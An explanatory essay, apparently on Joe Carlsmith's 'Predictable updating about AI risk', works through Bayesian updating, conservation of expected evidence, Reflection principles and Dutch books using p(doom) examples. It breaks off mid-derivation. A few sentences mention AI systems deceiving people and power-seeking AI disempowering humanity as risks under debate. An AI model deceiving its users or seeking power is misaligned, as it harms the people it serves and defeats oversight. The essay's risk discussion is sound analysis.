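# Should You Change Your Mind About AI Risk Before the Evidence Arrives?

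## The two pieces of advice and the rule they appeal to

Predictable updating is a change of mind that a person could have foreseen. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that people should already be as worried as they will be once they can see advanced machine intelligence up close. The essay begins by describing what happened after releases such as OpenAI's GPT-4. People played with the new model, it beat the previous one, and many who had not worried about AI causing a catastrophe became much more worried.

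Carlsmith grants that becoming more worried after a new model's release can be reasonable. Some people did not expect AI to improve so fast, and others had not foreseen that experts would sign open letters or quit their jobs over it, so they learned something. It is odder when someone expected a model about this good, got one, and became much more worried anyway. If they could have predicted both the model and the worry, it is hard to see what they learned from the release. Carlsmith admits to having reacted this way.

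People arguing about AI risk usually cite probabilities. A credence is the probability a person gives a claim at a given time, and a person's p(doom) is their credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who quote a p(doom) differ over what counts as doom, what years the figure covers, and whether it assumes that anyone builds human-level AI at all, so two figures may well not be comparable. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

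A person's p(doom) by a given date depends partly on when they expect advanced AI to arrive, because it is roughly the chance that such AI exists by then times the chance of catastrophe if it does. Some people, including a commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines*, also think an early arrival would be riskier than a late one, so news of faster progress raises their estimates of both chances.

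### Moving early and following the trend

Carlsmith's remedy is advance updating, which means changing a credence now because one expects future evidence to change it. Carlsmith argues that people can predict that AI will get a lot better in the coming years, so they should "worry, now, accordingly". If they do this properly, then on average they will be just as scared before meeting GPT-5 or GPT-6 as after, though neither was out at the time.

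The advice is much older than GPT-4. In 2008 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they had changed their minds about, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how he changes his mind in general. If he believed that in a year he would give some hypothesis a higher probability than he gives it today, he wrote, he "could raise the probability right away". He would defer to his future self in this way provided that this later self was better informed and at least as rational. On LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, the volunteer-edited wiki page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the advice without any condition: "Once you know your destination, you are already there."

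A 2022 LessWrong post, *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, extends the idea to studying. It grew out of a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the forum's most influential writers. Yudkowsky had suggested that other people might need to work through a few dozen exercises before they understood utility as he does, whereas he, if told this, would see how the exercises were going to change his mind and skip them. The post also compares a good reasoner to a deep stock market. Traders who can foresee what everyone will believe tomorrow buy or sell today, so today's price already reflects tomorrow's belief.

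Trend extrapolation means changing a credence now because one's past revisions have mostly gone in one direction. The shortest statement of this advice is a tweet by the AI researcher Connor Leahy, which Carlsmith quotes: "just update all the way, bro". In *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user tailcalled (2023) described a situation that prompts the advice. Someone's credence that AI is a serious risk rises in small steps over a long period, and they never find much evidence against it. Onlookers complain that the steps are too small and say the person should notice the trend and go straight to the end of it.

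Yudkowsky made a similar point on Facebook. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others update slowly "in excruciatingly predictable directions", having jumped ahead of them six years earlier, so that your remaining life can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, would get saner numbers by asking what its own forecast would be in three years. The two pieces of advice are easy to confuse here, because someone could answer that question either by thinking hard about the evidence to come or by just extending the forecast's past trend.

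Advance updating relies on a prediction about what evidence is likely to turn up and how far it should move a person who sees it, while trend extrapolation relies on a record of past revisions. Someone who has said 5% for years and now expects next year's models to be alarming may have a reason to move, but has no trend to follow. Someone who has gone from 2% to 4% to 7% to 11%, with no particular idea what next year will bring, has a trend, but the four figures don't determine whether it ends at 15%, 100% or somewhere else. One commenter on tailcalled's post made roughly this complaint, that nobody can know what "all the way" means until the revisions have stopped.

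### Conservation of expected evidence

Both pieces of advice borrow their authority from the theory of Bayesian updating, which describes how a credence should respond to evidence. Write P(H) for a person's credence in a hypothesis H. On observing some evidence E, and nothing else, the person should move to P(H|E), the probability of H given E, which Bayes' theorem supplies:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

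Credence in a hypothesis H goes up if the evidence E was more likely if H is true than it was overall, and down if it was less likely. Bostrom illustrates this in his answer to Edge with a friend's birthday. Before he knows anything about it, his credence that it falls on 11 August is about 1/365. When the friend says that it does, his credence rises to nearly 100%. It doesn't reach 100% because he may have misheard or the friend may be joking.

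The theorem that matters here concerns the moment before the friend speaks. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it the name by which people in this debate know it: a coherent credence now equals the probability-weighted average of the credences one expects to hold later. The proof takes one line. Either E happens or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

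The terms on the right are the two credences the person might end up with, each multiplied by the chance of ending up there. In the birthday example, there is a 1/365 chance that the friend's answer will raise the credence in 11 August to about 1, and a 364/365 chance that it will lower it to about 0. The weighted average is the 1/365 he started with. Mathematicians, who had the result long before it had this name, call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 work by Goldstein for the version about beliefs.

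Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote a bitter account of how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because they said witches take care to seem virtuous. In the notation above, they treated P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) as both higher than P(H), but P(H) is a weighted average of the two and can't be lower than both. They should have either counted one of the two lives as evidence of innocence or admitted that a woman's way of life wasn't evidence either way.

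People have drawn two pieces of advice from the same theorem, and they seem to conflict. Yudkowsky concluded that merely expecting to see some evidence should not shift a belief. LessWrong's wiki editors conclude that anyone who anticipates a shift in a particular direction should make it now. Both can be right, for people in different positions. Someone with coherent credences has already accounted for the evidence that might come, so they have no shift to make in advance. But suppose someone puts the risk at 10% today and, when pressed, says they expect to put it at 30% on average next year, after seeing more. If they expect evidence to cause that change, the two beliefs are inconsistent, and updating now is a way to fix them. Carlsmith thinks this kind of inconsistency arises easily, for instance in people who already expect GPT-6 to be frighteningly capable but have not yet felt what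 encountering it would be like.

The theorem does not show which of the two numbers is mistaken. It could be the 10% or the forecast of 30%, or the person may foresee that fear rather than evidence will push the number up. Bostrom's condition addresses this by requiring that the future self be better informed, and no less rational, before the person adopts its opinion.

### Why the direction can still be predictable

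A rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move next, although the theorem is commonly taken to mean that they never can. Bostrom came close to this mistake in 2008 when he wrote that changes in his beliefs should ideally "approximate a random walk, like the stock market". Carlsmith gives a counterexample. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle the matter. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise to 100%. But they should not raise it to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0% instead.

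The expected future credence is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, the same as the current one. A 99% chance of going up by 1 point balances a 1% chance of going down by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. The rule fixes the average of a person's future credences but not the likely direction of the next change, so someone can be nearly certain of that direction without any fault in their reasoning.

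Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, puts the same confusion first on a list of errors in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), and admits that he used a wrong version of the principle himself for some time. His example is a universal law that a person already mostly believes. A counterexample could appear at any moment and would destroy the belief, so each time one doesn't appear, the belief should grow a little. The person can therefore be as confident that their credence will rise as they are in the law itself. The claim that nobody can predict the direction of the change is exactly true only in symmetric cases, where the person starts at 50-50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

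A coherent person's credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. A random walk in which steps up and steps down are equally likely and equally large is a martingale. So is the credence of the newspaper reader, which almost always goes up a little and once in a hundred times collapses. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a post that treats p(doom) as wandering at random until it hits 0 or 1, accepted that beliefs should form a martingale but saw no reason why they should follow a random walk in particular. The theorem doesn't require them to, so Yudkowsky's "random epistemic walk" is too strong if he meant it literally. Carlsmith warns that when talk of this kind leaves out the words "in expectation", readers can take it to rule out every sort of predictable change.

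The theorem therefore supports trend extrapolation much less than its advocates suppose. Conservation of expected evidence constrains what a person should expect from now on, whereas a run of upward revisions has already happened. The run may be a symptom of sluggish updating, in which a person moves only part of the way that their evidence warrants. It may also be the ordinary path of a sound credence, whose likely small rises offset an unlikely large fall. tailcalled suspects that the advice began as a misreading of the theorem. The claim that a present belief should equal the expectation of future beliefs does sound at first like an instruction to predict where the trend will end and adopt that belief now. Carlsmith imagines a person who follows this advice. A candidate keeps rising in the polls, and the person, whose credence in a win has reached 95%, moves to 100% to avoid a predictable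 update later. In doing so, they dismiss a 5% chance of defeat that the polls gave them good reason to keep.

Advance updating survives this better, since it at least concerns the right thing, but it also has problems, some of which trend extrapolation shares. A gut reaction, meaning how real or frightening something feels, is not a credence, and a person who foresees being frightened has not yet foreseen any evidence. The same piece of evidence can also be double counted, moving a credence more than once, either because the person updates before it arrives and again afterwards or because they hear it from several sources. And someone trying to correct their own slowness to update may overcorrect, moving past the credence that the evidence supports.

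## When expecting to be convinced is a reason to move now

Carlsmith works through an example of advance updating with numbers. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that phrase means to them. If it is, they put AI doom, by which Carlsmith means an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, at 50%. If it isn't, they put it at 10%. Their credence in doom today should therefore be

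0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

Someone who holds all three opinions and still gives a p(doom) of 10% is contradicting themselves, and they can find that out without waiting for GPT-6.

Carlsmith's worry is that people often don't break the question down at all. They consult a general feeling about doom, GPT-6 is too far off to feel like much, and a low number comes out. Breaking it down may not save them either. Suppose they do consider a scary-smart GPT-6, but from a distance, and guess that it would put them at only 20%. Then they get

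0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%

The arithmetic is right, and 18% is consistent with everything this person has said. But if seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 would in fact raise their estimate to 50%, then they were wrong to predict 20%, and the 18% calculated from that prediction is wrong too.

### Betting against the understated number

A bettor could exploit this gap, if we ignore the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. The bettor asks the person to agree now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. At 20%, the ticket would be worth only $20 to them, so they agree. Then GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, their credence rises to 50%, and they have to accept $30 for a ticket they now value at $50.

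So far this is only a deal they regret. If GPT-6 disappoints, no sale takes place, and if doom never comes they keep the $30. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts as each is offered but that together lose them money whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives a general recipe for building one, and Carlsmith's numbers fit it. The bettor agrees to buy the ticket for $20 if GPT-6 is scary smart, a price the seller considers fair. They also make a side bet in which the bettor wins $24 if GPT-6 is not scary smart and pays $6 if it is, which is fair to a seller who thinks scary smart is 80% likely. If GPT-6 is scary smart, the bettor buys the ticket and immediately sells it back for $50, which the seller, who now puts doom at 50%, again considers fair.

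| Bettor's gain | GPT-6 is scary smart | GPT-6 is not scary smart |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought at $20, sold back at $50 | +$30 | $0 |
| Side bet on GPT-6 | −$6 | +$24 |
| Total | +$24 | +$24 |

Whether doom happens makes no difference, because the bettor no longer holds the ticket. In Briggs's notation the gain per dollar staked is d(r − n), where d is the person's credence that the evidence will come, n is the credence they say they would have if it did, and r is the credence they actually move to. Here that is 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.24. This equals the gap between the average of the person's future credences, 42%, and their credence today, 18%, so the sure loss on a $100 ticket measures that gap.

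### What remains to update when GPT-6 arrives

Someone who sees an 80% chance that GPT-6 will move them to 50%, and a 20% chance that it will disappoint and leave them at 10%, should go to the weighted average, 42%, now. Going all the way to 50% because they expect to end up there would treat the 80% chance as a certainty. If they had been at 10%, they should move up 32 points today and the last eight only if GPT-6 proves alarmingly intelligent.

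Moving the whole way early can also lead to double counting. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. On Carlsmith's numbers, a scary-smart GPT-6 has a probability of about 95% if doom is coming (0.40/0.42) and about 69% if it isn't (0.40/0.58), so the ratio is about 1.38. Updating means multiplying the odds by this ratio. Someone at 42% has odds of 42 to 58, so seeing GPT-6 moves them to even odds, or 50%, which is correct. Someone who had already jumped to 50% would move to about 58%, because they would count GPT-6 twice, first when they predicted it and again when they saw it.

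The early jumper's estimate is also too high if GPT-6 disappoints. A disappointing GPT-6 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, which lowers the careful person's estimate from 42% to 10%, but lowers the jumper's from 50% to only about 13%.

A practical defence is to write down the conditional forecasts as well as the overall figure. A conditional forecast is a credence stated now for the case where a specified event happens. This example has two, 50% and 10%, and a forecaster who has recorded them can look up the relevant one when GPT-6 comes out. A forecaster who remembers only the overall figure has to decide afresh how alarming GPT-6 is, and may well forget how much of that alarm the figure already accounts for.

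People shouldn't hold themselves too strictly to these forecasts, though. "50% if scary smart" is an average over many possible versions of GPT-6, and the real one will have details the label left out, such as whether it deceives its users. Carlsmith points out that someone could coherently average 10% given a scary-smart GPT-6 while expecting to jump to 99% in one case out of twenty and to fall almost to zero in another. So someone who ends up at 58% hasn't necessarily counted anything twice, but they need a reason for the extra eight points other than the smartness they had already forecast.

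### How much future worry a low number allows

Carlsmith offers a check for the many people who have a low credence in AI risk but no scenario as definite as his. A coherent person should think there is at most a 1/x chance that their credence will ever rise x-fold, so at most a 50% chance that it will ever double and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold.

The reason is the weighted average again. Suppose a person's credence is p, and they give probability q to its being at least x times p on some later date. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average of their later credences is at least q × x × p. That average has to equal p, so q can't exceed 1/x. The same limit applies to the chance that their credence reaches x times p at any time, even if it falls again afterward. To see why, suppose we stop tracking the credence when it first reaches x times p. For a martingale,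 stopping this way leaves the average unchanged, so the same argument works. This result is called Ville's inequality. A person at 10% who is about to learn the truth is exactly at the limit, with a 10% chance of going up tenfold, to 100%.

In the GPT-6 example, a coherent person at 42% can expect to reach 50% with a probability of at most 84% (42 divided by 50). The actual probability is 80%, which is within that limit. For someone at 18%, the limit is 36%, but their actual chance of reaching 50% at some point is at least 80%, given how they will react to GPT-6.

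Carlsmith applies the limit to the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for AI risk, who reviewed Carlsmith's earlier report on power-seeking AI and put the chance of doom by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 1%. Suppose GPT-6's abilities then make them feel that doom is at least 1% likely. They should have given at most a one in 50,000 chance to GPT-6 being that capable. If they had instead thought such abilities more likely than not, seeing them could at most double their credence, to 0.00004%.

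Thorstad's own reasoning left even less room for capable AI to change his mind. He reached his figure by multiplying six probabilities, and he put 75% on the first, that sufficiently powerful and agentic AI would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. Learning that this had happened would raise his figure by only a third. Nearly all his scepticism came from later steps, such as the 0.1% he gave to the claim that AI with the intended goals would be much harder to build than AI with the wrong goals that still looked worth deploying.

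Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still finds those later steps unconvincing. He accepts for the sake of argument that power would help an AI achieve most goals it might have, but denies that the AI would therefore pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. He also thinks that language models show considerable moral understanding, which makes them less likely to misread an instruction catastrophically. On this view, a more capable model isn't frightening in itself, and the evidence that could change his mind would concern AI systems' motives. But the limit applies to that evidence too. Research on those motives is still going on, yet to keep the 2070 figure he would have to be more than 99.99% sure that nothing he ever learns about them will raise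 his estimate to even 0.2%.

Thorstad may not want to keep the figure. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later called it "too generous" but also said he was not convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. Carlsmith suspects the second remark reflects their deeper disagreement. If Thorstad doesn't regard the number as a credence, a theorem about credences doesn't apply to it.

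The limit is harder to avoid for people who say what would change their minds. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the chance of doom below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument. They say that a paper in *Nature*, or something equivalent, would take them above 1%, and they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within ten years. That possibility alone should put their estimate above 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand, so their current estimate is too low even if doom is impossible in every future without such a paper.

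The same applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, which would have to grow a hundredfold for their credence in doom to fall to 99%. So they have to be at least 99% sure that no alignment discovery, treaty or run of well-behaved models will ever bring their credence down to that level.

### Which future selves deserve deference

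So far the calculations have assumed that the later credence is one worth having. Philosophers have argued about when it is since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he named Reflection in a paper called "Belief and the Will". According to Reflection, a person who supposes that they will later have credence r in some claim A should, on that supposition, have credence r in it now:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

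P₀ stands for the person's present credences and P₁ for their later ones. Anyone who obeys Reflection has a present credence equal to the average of the credences they expect to have later. Conservation of expected evidence also uses an average, but of the credences that the possible evidence would support rather than the ones the person will actually hold. The two give different answers for a person who expects to end up believing something that the evidence doesn't support.

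*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) gives an everyday example. You are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain you could. If you know you will have ten drinks tonight, perhaps involuntarily, Reflection implies that you should already be certain, while sober, that you will be able to drive safely after them.

Drugs cause the same problem. Briggs retells a case by David Christensen in which an imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take LSQ is no reason to believe you can fly. In a case from Maher, a bookmaker offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $1 if you call it correctly and lose $2 if you don't, so you decline. Then you find a harmless pill that will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, but you can't tell in advance which.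 If you obeyed Reflection, you would expect to be right after taking the pill, so you would take it and bet. But you would still be guessing, and you would lose 50 cents on average.

William Talbott describes a case, which Briggs also retells, that involves no faulty reasoning. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti 10% of the time. Your later credence that you had it tonight will therefore be 10%. That credence will be sensible once you have forgotten, but it would be foolish to adopt it while you are eating the spaghetti.

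One of van Fraassen's two defences of Reflection was that a credence is a kind of commitment. He thought that people who won't stand behind their own future credences show a lack of integrity, like people who say they might not keep a promise of marriage if they made one. Maher replies that someone who violates Reflection is more like a person who says, "If I ever promised to marry you, I'd be making a foolish choice." That person may fully intend to keep any promise they make.

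The other defence was a Dutch book with the same structure as the one built from Carlsmith's numbers. Maher objects that the victim can see it coming. Suppose the ticket seller knows that GPT-6 will raise their probability to 50%, thinks this will be just panic, and expects to buy the ticket back at $50 when it happens. They can work out today that the trades would lose them $24 in total, and refuse the first one. *Distorted Reflection* cites a reply by Brian Skyrms that Briggs finds compelling, so the objection isn't decisive. But *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) also concludes that the Dutch book for Reflection fails. It argues that without some dubious assumptions of infallibility, people who violate Reflection can avoid a sure loss if they update by conditionalization (philosophers' name for Bayesian updating), though people who update in any other way can't.

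Christensen went further and concluded that credences held at different times don't need to fit together any more than two people's do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences without some coherence over time. In Briggs's view, the two Dutch books reveal different faults. Breaking the rule of conditionalization is incoherent, like believing both a claim and its negation. Violating Reflection shows only self-doubt, which is like believing that one believes both. A self-doubting person must be wrong about something, but their beliefs don't contradict one another, and they may have good evidence that they are unreliable.

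Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen answered the critics with an argument that didn't rely on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats the original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes of opinion, which would exclude cases like that of Ulysses.

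Briggs repairs the principle by specifying exactly when it holds. Under the repaired version, Qualified Reflection, you have to defer to your later credences if you are certain that you will update by conditionalization and that whatever evidence you update on will be true. Briggs derives this from the axioms of probability plus a few idealizing assumptions, including that people know their own present credences perfectly. LSQ violates one condition or the other, depending on whether it spoils your reasoning or plants false evidence. The spaghetti eater violates the first, since conditionalizing on new evidence never involves losing old evidence. In other words, a future self deserves deference if they will have all of your current evidence and more, and will reason well from all of it.

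Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs adds a version for people with doubts, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what their evidence by then would support. Briggs illustrates it with Maher's example of a magician named Persi, who is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed and is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. If he says heads, you will be 100% sure of heads, but the evidence will support only 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing. So D is 5 percentage points, and if you suppose now that you will end up certain of heads, you should be 95% confident that the coin landed heads.

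The answer in Carlsmith's example depends on D. If the person trusts the reaction they will have to a scary-smart GPT-6, D is zero, the conditional credence is 50% and the answer today is 42%. If they think 15 of those 50 points will be panic, the conditional credence is 35% and the answer is 30%. If they think the whole jump from 20% to 50% will be panic, they should stay at 18%, however sure they are that the jump will happen. So a person has to judge how good their reasons will be, as well as predict that they will be convinced. In this example, that judgement can change the answer by up to 24 percentage points.

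D can be zero even for people who expect to misjudge the evidence, as long as they think they are as likely to overrate it as to underrate it, and by as much. It can also be negative for someone who expects to underreact to worrying evidence. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he allows that fear can distort judgment. He wouldn't tell someone with a flying phobia to adopt in advance the fear they will feel on the plane. He also insists that anyone who would take future fear as a reason to worry now should take future calm as a reason to worry less.

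The hardest case for this account, from Luc Bovens, is one where nothing is wrong with the future self. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs accepts that the scientist should lower their confidence today if they will be judging well on true evidence. Many people feel the scientist shouldn't doubt the hypothesis yet, since expecting contrary evidence isn't the same as having it. But Briggs's answer seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is evidence the scientist already has, and it suggests that people in the excitement of the moment overestimate how well the data support their hypothesis. Someone who knows that well-informed people in their own position have generally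 become more worried about AI, and for good reasons, has a similar reason to become more worried now.

Another of Briggs's examples shows why the words "for good reasons" matter. You are considering a PhD programme where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and you are 90% confident that a few years there would make you believe in God. If you think the programme would ruin your standards of evidence, your expected conversion is no evidence about God. If you think it would teach you to notice evidence you have been missing, you should move towards belief before you enrol. If you expect some of both, you should discount the conversion as you would discount Persi's word. The same reasoning applies to someone who expects to grow alarmed about AI because they are about to take a job where all their colleagues are alarmed.

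### Tiny probabilities and old mistakes

Carlsmith warns against pressing this mathematics too hard on people who give very small probabilities. He imagines someone pestering a friend for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The friend thinks the question is silly but finally says one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner triumphantly concludes that the friend is a terrible Bayesian, because the probability has risen by a factor of ten billion, which the friend should have thought almost impossible.

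In that second, the friend has thought a little longer but learned nothing new about potatoes. The 1/x limit applies to an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know and has a probability for everything they might come to believe. People don't produce such tiny numbers that way, and they have no feel for how one in 10⁵⁰ differs from one in 10⁴⁰. Carlsmith thinks arguments over p(doom) are worth having and quite unlike those over potatoes, but a milder version of the problem remains. Someone at 5% who says they will probably be at 20% next year is being inconsistent and should fix it. For someone at one in five million, the limit is more useful for checking whether they meant the number.

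People can also misapply the mathematics to their own beliefs. Suppose someone once put the risk at 0.00002%, has since seen demonstrations of AI systems deceiving people and seen AI increasingly run laboratories, and now feels that 20% is about right. They notice that this is a millionfold rise and that nothing they have seen was a one-in-a-million surprise, so they hold the new number down to stay consistent with the old one. Carlsmith thinks this is a mistake, because the old number may have been far too low. He recommends saying "oops" and moving to the new number, as he did when he more than doubled his own published estimate of 5%. He gives the same advice to people who are almost sure of doom and begin to see signs of hope.

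Breaking the limit is a sign that one of the two numbers was wrong. If the person allows even a 1% chance that they botched the original estimate, a mistake started out ten thousand times more likely than a one-in-a-million surprise. Still, they should check what the old estimate rested on before they discard it. They may have forgotten something they knew when they made it, like the spaghetti eater the morning after.

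## What a run of revisions in one direction shows

Someone whose p(doom) has gone up at every revision for years may have made no mistake. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives a simple example. Suppose a person believes that AI will cause an apocalypse unless someone first solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A solution could come at any time, but each month without one leaves less time for it to arrive, so p(doom) rises a little. If a convincing solution did appear, p(doom) would fall almost to zero.

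Suppose, for illustration, that the person expects dangerous AI in exactly ten years and sees a 1% chance of a solution in each month before then. Their p(doom) is the chance that 120 months pass without a solution, which is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Next month has a 99% chance of raising it by 0.3 points and a 1% chance of lowering it by 30 points, so the expected change is zero. If five years pass without a solution, their p(doom) will have risen sixty times, never fallen, and reached 55%, with a 45% chance that someone finds a solution in the remaining five years. The monthly increases also grow, from 0.3 points at the start to a full point at the end, so even an accelerating rise can be sound.

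Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that rational forecasts often drift in one direction even when no deadline is approaching. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, because they thought he would probably win and that most signs would point that way. Lewis suggests that good news might raise their forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, so the expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely. He writes that "your current credence governs the bias in its expected future updates", meaning that someone above 50% should usually expect to drift up and someone below 50% to drift down.

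A p(doom) that started low and keeps rising is harder to explain, because a person at 5% should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in. Carlsmith calls steadily growing worry a red flag for such people. But he also describes an exception, suggested to him by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which you can expect to become more worried about something you think probably won't happen. In the example, you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is therefore 8%, and there is an 80% chance that in a mile you will see no sign and go up to 10%.

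Someone may be in the same position with AI if they think human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070 but will probably be safe. As the years pass without progress stalling, their p(doom) should rise, but only slightly. Learning that the waterfall exists divides the 8% by 0.8, which gives 10%. Carlsmith published an estimate of 5% and a 65% credence that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070, so the arrival of that AI should by itself have raised his estimate only to about 8%. If you pass the place where the sign should have been and jump to 50%, the missing sign can't explain the jump. Either you have learned something about the size of the waterfall, or your original 8% was too low.

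The example also works only if the two kinds of waterfall sound the same from a mile away. If you could hear a big one coming, a quiet river should reassure you well before you reached the edge. Carlsmith thinks some dangers from AI might give no such warning, but he expects at least some clues in advance, so he expects people's estimates to start moving towards the truth at some point.

### The case for suspecting sluggishness

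In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky describes how a run of small revisions kept him from seeing one large mistake. In the late 1990s he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, assuming this could only be good. By 2001 he had added a contingency plan for safety. Having that plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance. No single revision was big enough to make him rethink his strategy, so each time he patched his arguments and kept most of his plans. He now thinks he should have stopped and questioned everything he had built on the old assumption.

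tailcalled accepts that people in some situations should move all the way at once. Someone's low estimate may depend on one specific obstacle to dangerous AI, and if the obstacle disappears, so does the reason for the low estimate. A commenter on the post described something like this. They had kept a few "trip wires", and the last went off when Minerva, a language model, turned out to be able to do mathematics. Their median date for advanced AI moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. But outsiders can rarely tell whether someone is in this position, tailcalled warns, because people seldom share the full reasoning behind their estimates.

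*Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* examines a passage in which Yudkowsky describes learning about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved his opinion the same way. If every possible fact would have done so, his original opinion broke conservation of expected evidence, as the witch accusers' reasoning did. A run of revisions in one direction is weaker evidence of this mistake, because it includes only the facts that turned up, and others might have moved you the other way.

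Still, a run is some evidence of sluggishness. A commenter replying to Lewis guessed that the steady drifts on Metaculus were about twice as likely if its users updated sluggishly as if they updated correctly, but stressed that the ratio was made up. Someone who started 30% sure that the users were sluggish would have odds of 3 to 7. Doubling these gives 6 to 7, or about 46%. Someone who started at 10% would move to 18%, and someone at 50% would move to 67%.

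Whether 2:1 is about right depends on the kind of evidence coming in. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely and equally strong. A person who updates fully has a 1 in 16 chance of making five revisions in the same direction. If a person moves only halfway each time, consecutive revisions agree about two times in three, and all five agree about one time in five, so the ratio is roughly 3:1. But the person waiting for an alignment solution has a 95% chance of five monthly rises in a row whether they update fully or sluggishly. The ratio is then close to 1:1, and the run gives them almost no evidence about which way they update.

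People also disagree about how common sluggishness is. The commenter thought it common among forecasters, and Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones in 50 of 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults of overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

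Some runs of revisions look predictable only in hindsight. Suppose researchers are estimating how well a new vaccine works. They reasonably start near the average for vaccines, so if this one is unusually good, trial after trial will raise their estimate. Those increases look inevitable to anyone who now knows how good the vaccine is, but the researchers couldn't have known to expect them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed to work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets that seem to update predictably about interest rates. Such runs can arise when Bayesians learn about something that changes slowly. Traders who see an unexpectedly low rate can't yet tell whether the change is temporary or lasting, so they revise their forecasts a little. If it is lasting, the next surprise will be in the same direction.

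It also doesn't prove much if other people keep coming round to your view, as Yudkowsky says they do to his. Lewis imagines ten events to which the consensus correctly gives a 90% chance each, so nine of them happen. A forecaster who says 99% for all ten will see the consensus move towards their view nine times and away from it once. They will seem to be ahead of the crowd, but they are overconfident and have no extra knowledge. Their Brier score, an average of squared errors where lower is better, is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the crowd.

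### How much further a sluggish person should go

Suppose the person really is sluggish. How far they still have to go depends on how sluggish they are, and a simple model shows how. It is an illustration, and real people are unlikely to be this regular. Let w be the warranted credence, meaning the one that the evidence in hand supports, and let k be the fraction of the distance to w that the person covers at each revision. Someone who updates fully has a k of 1. If the person has just made a revision of size r, then r was k times the old gap, and (1 − k) times the old gap is left. So

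remaining gap = r × (1 − k)/k

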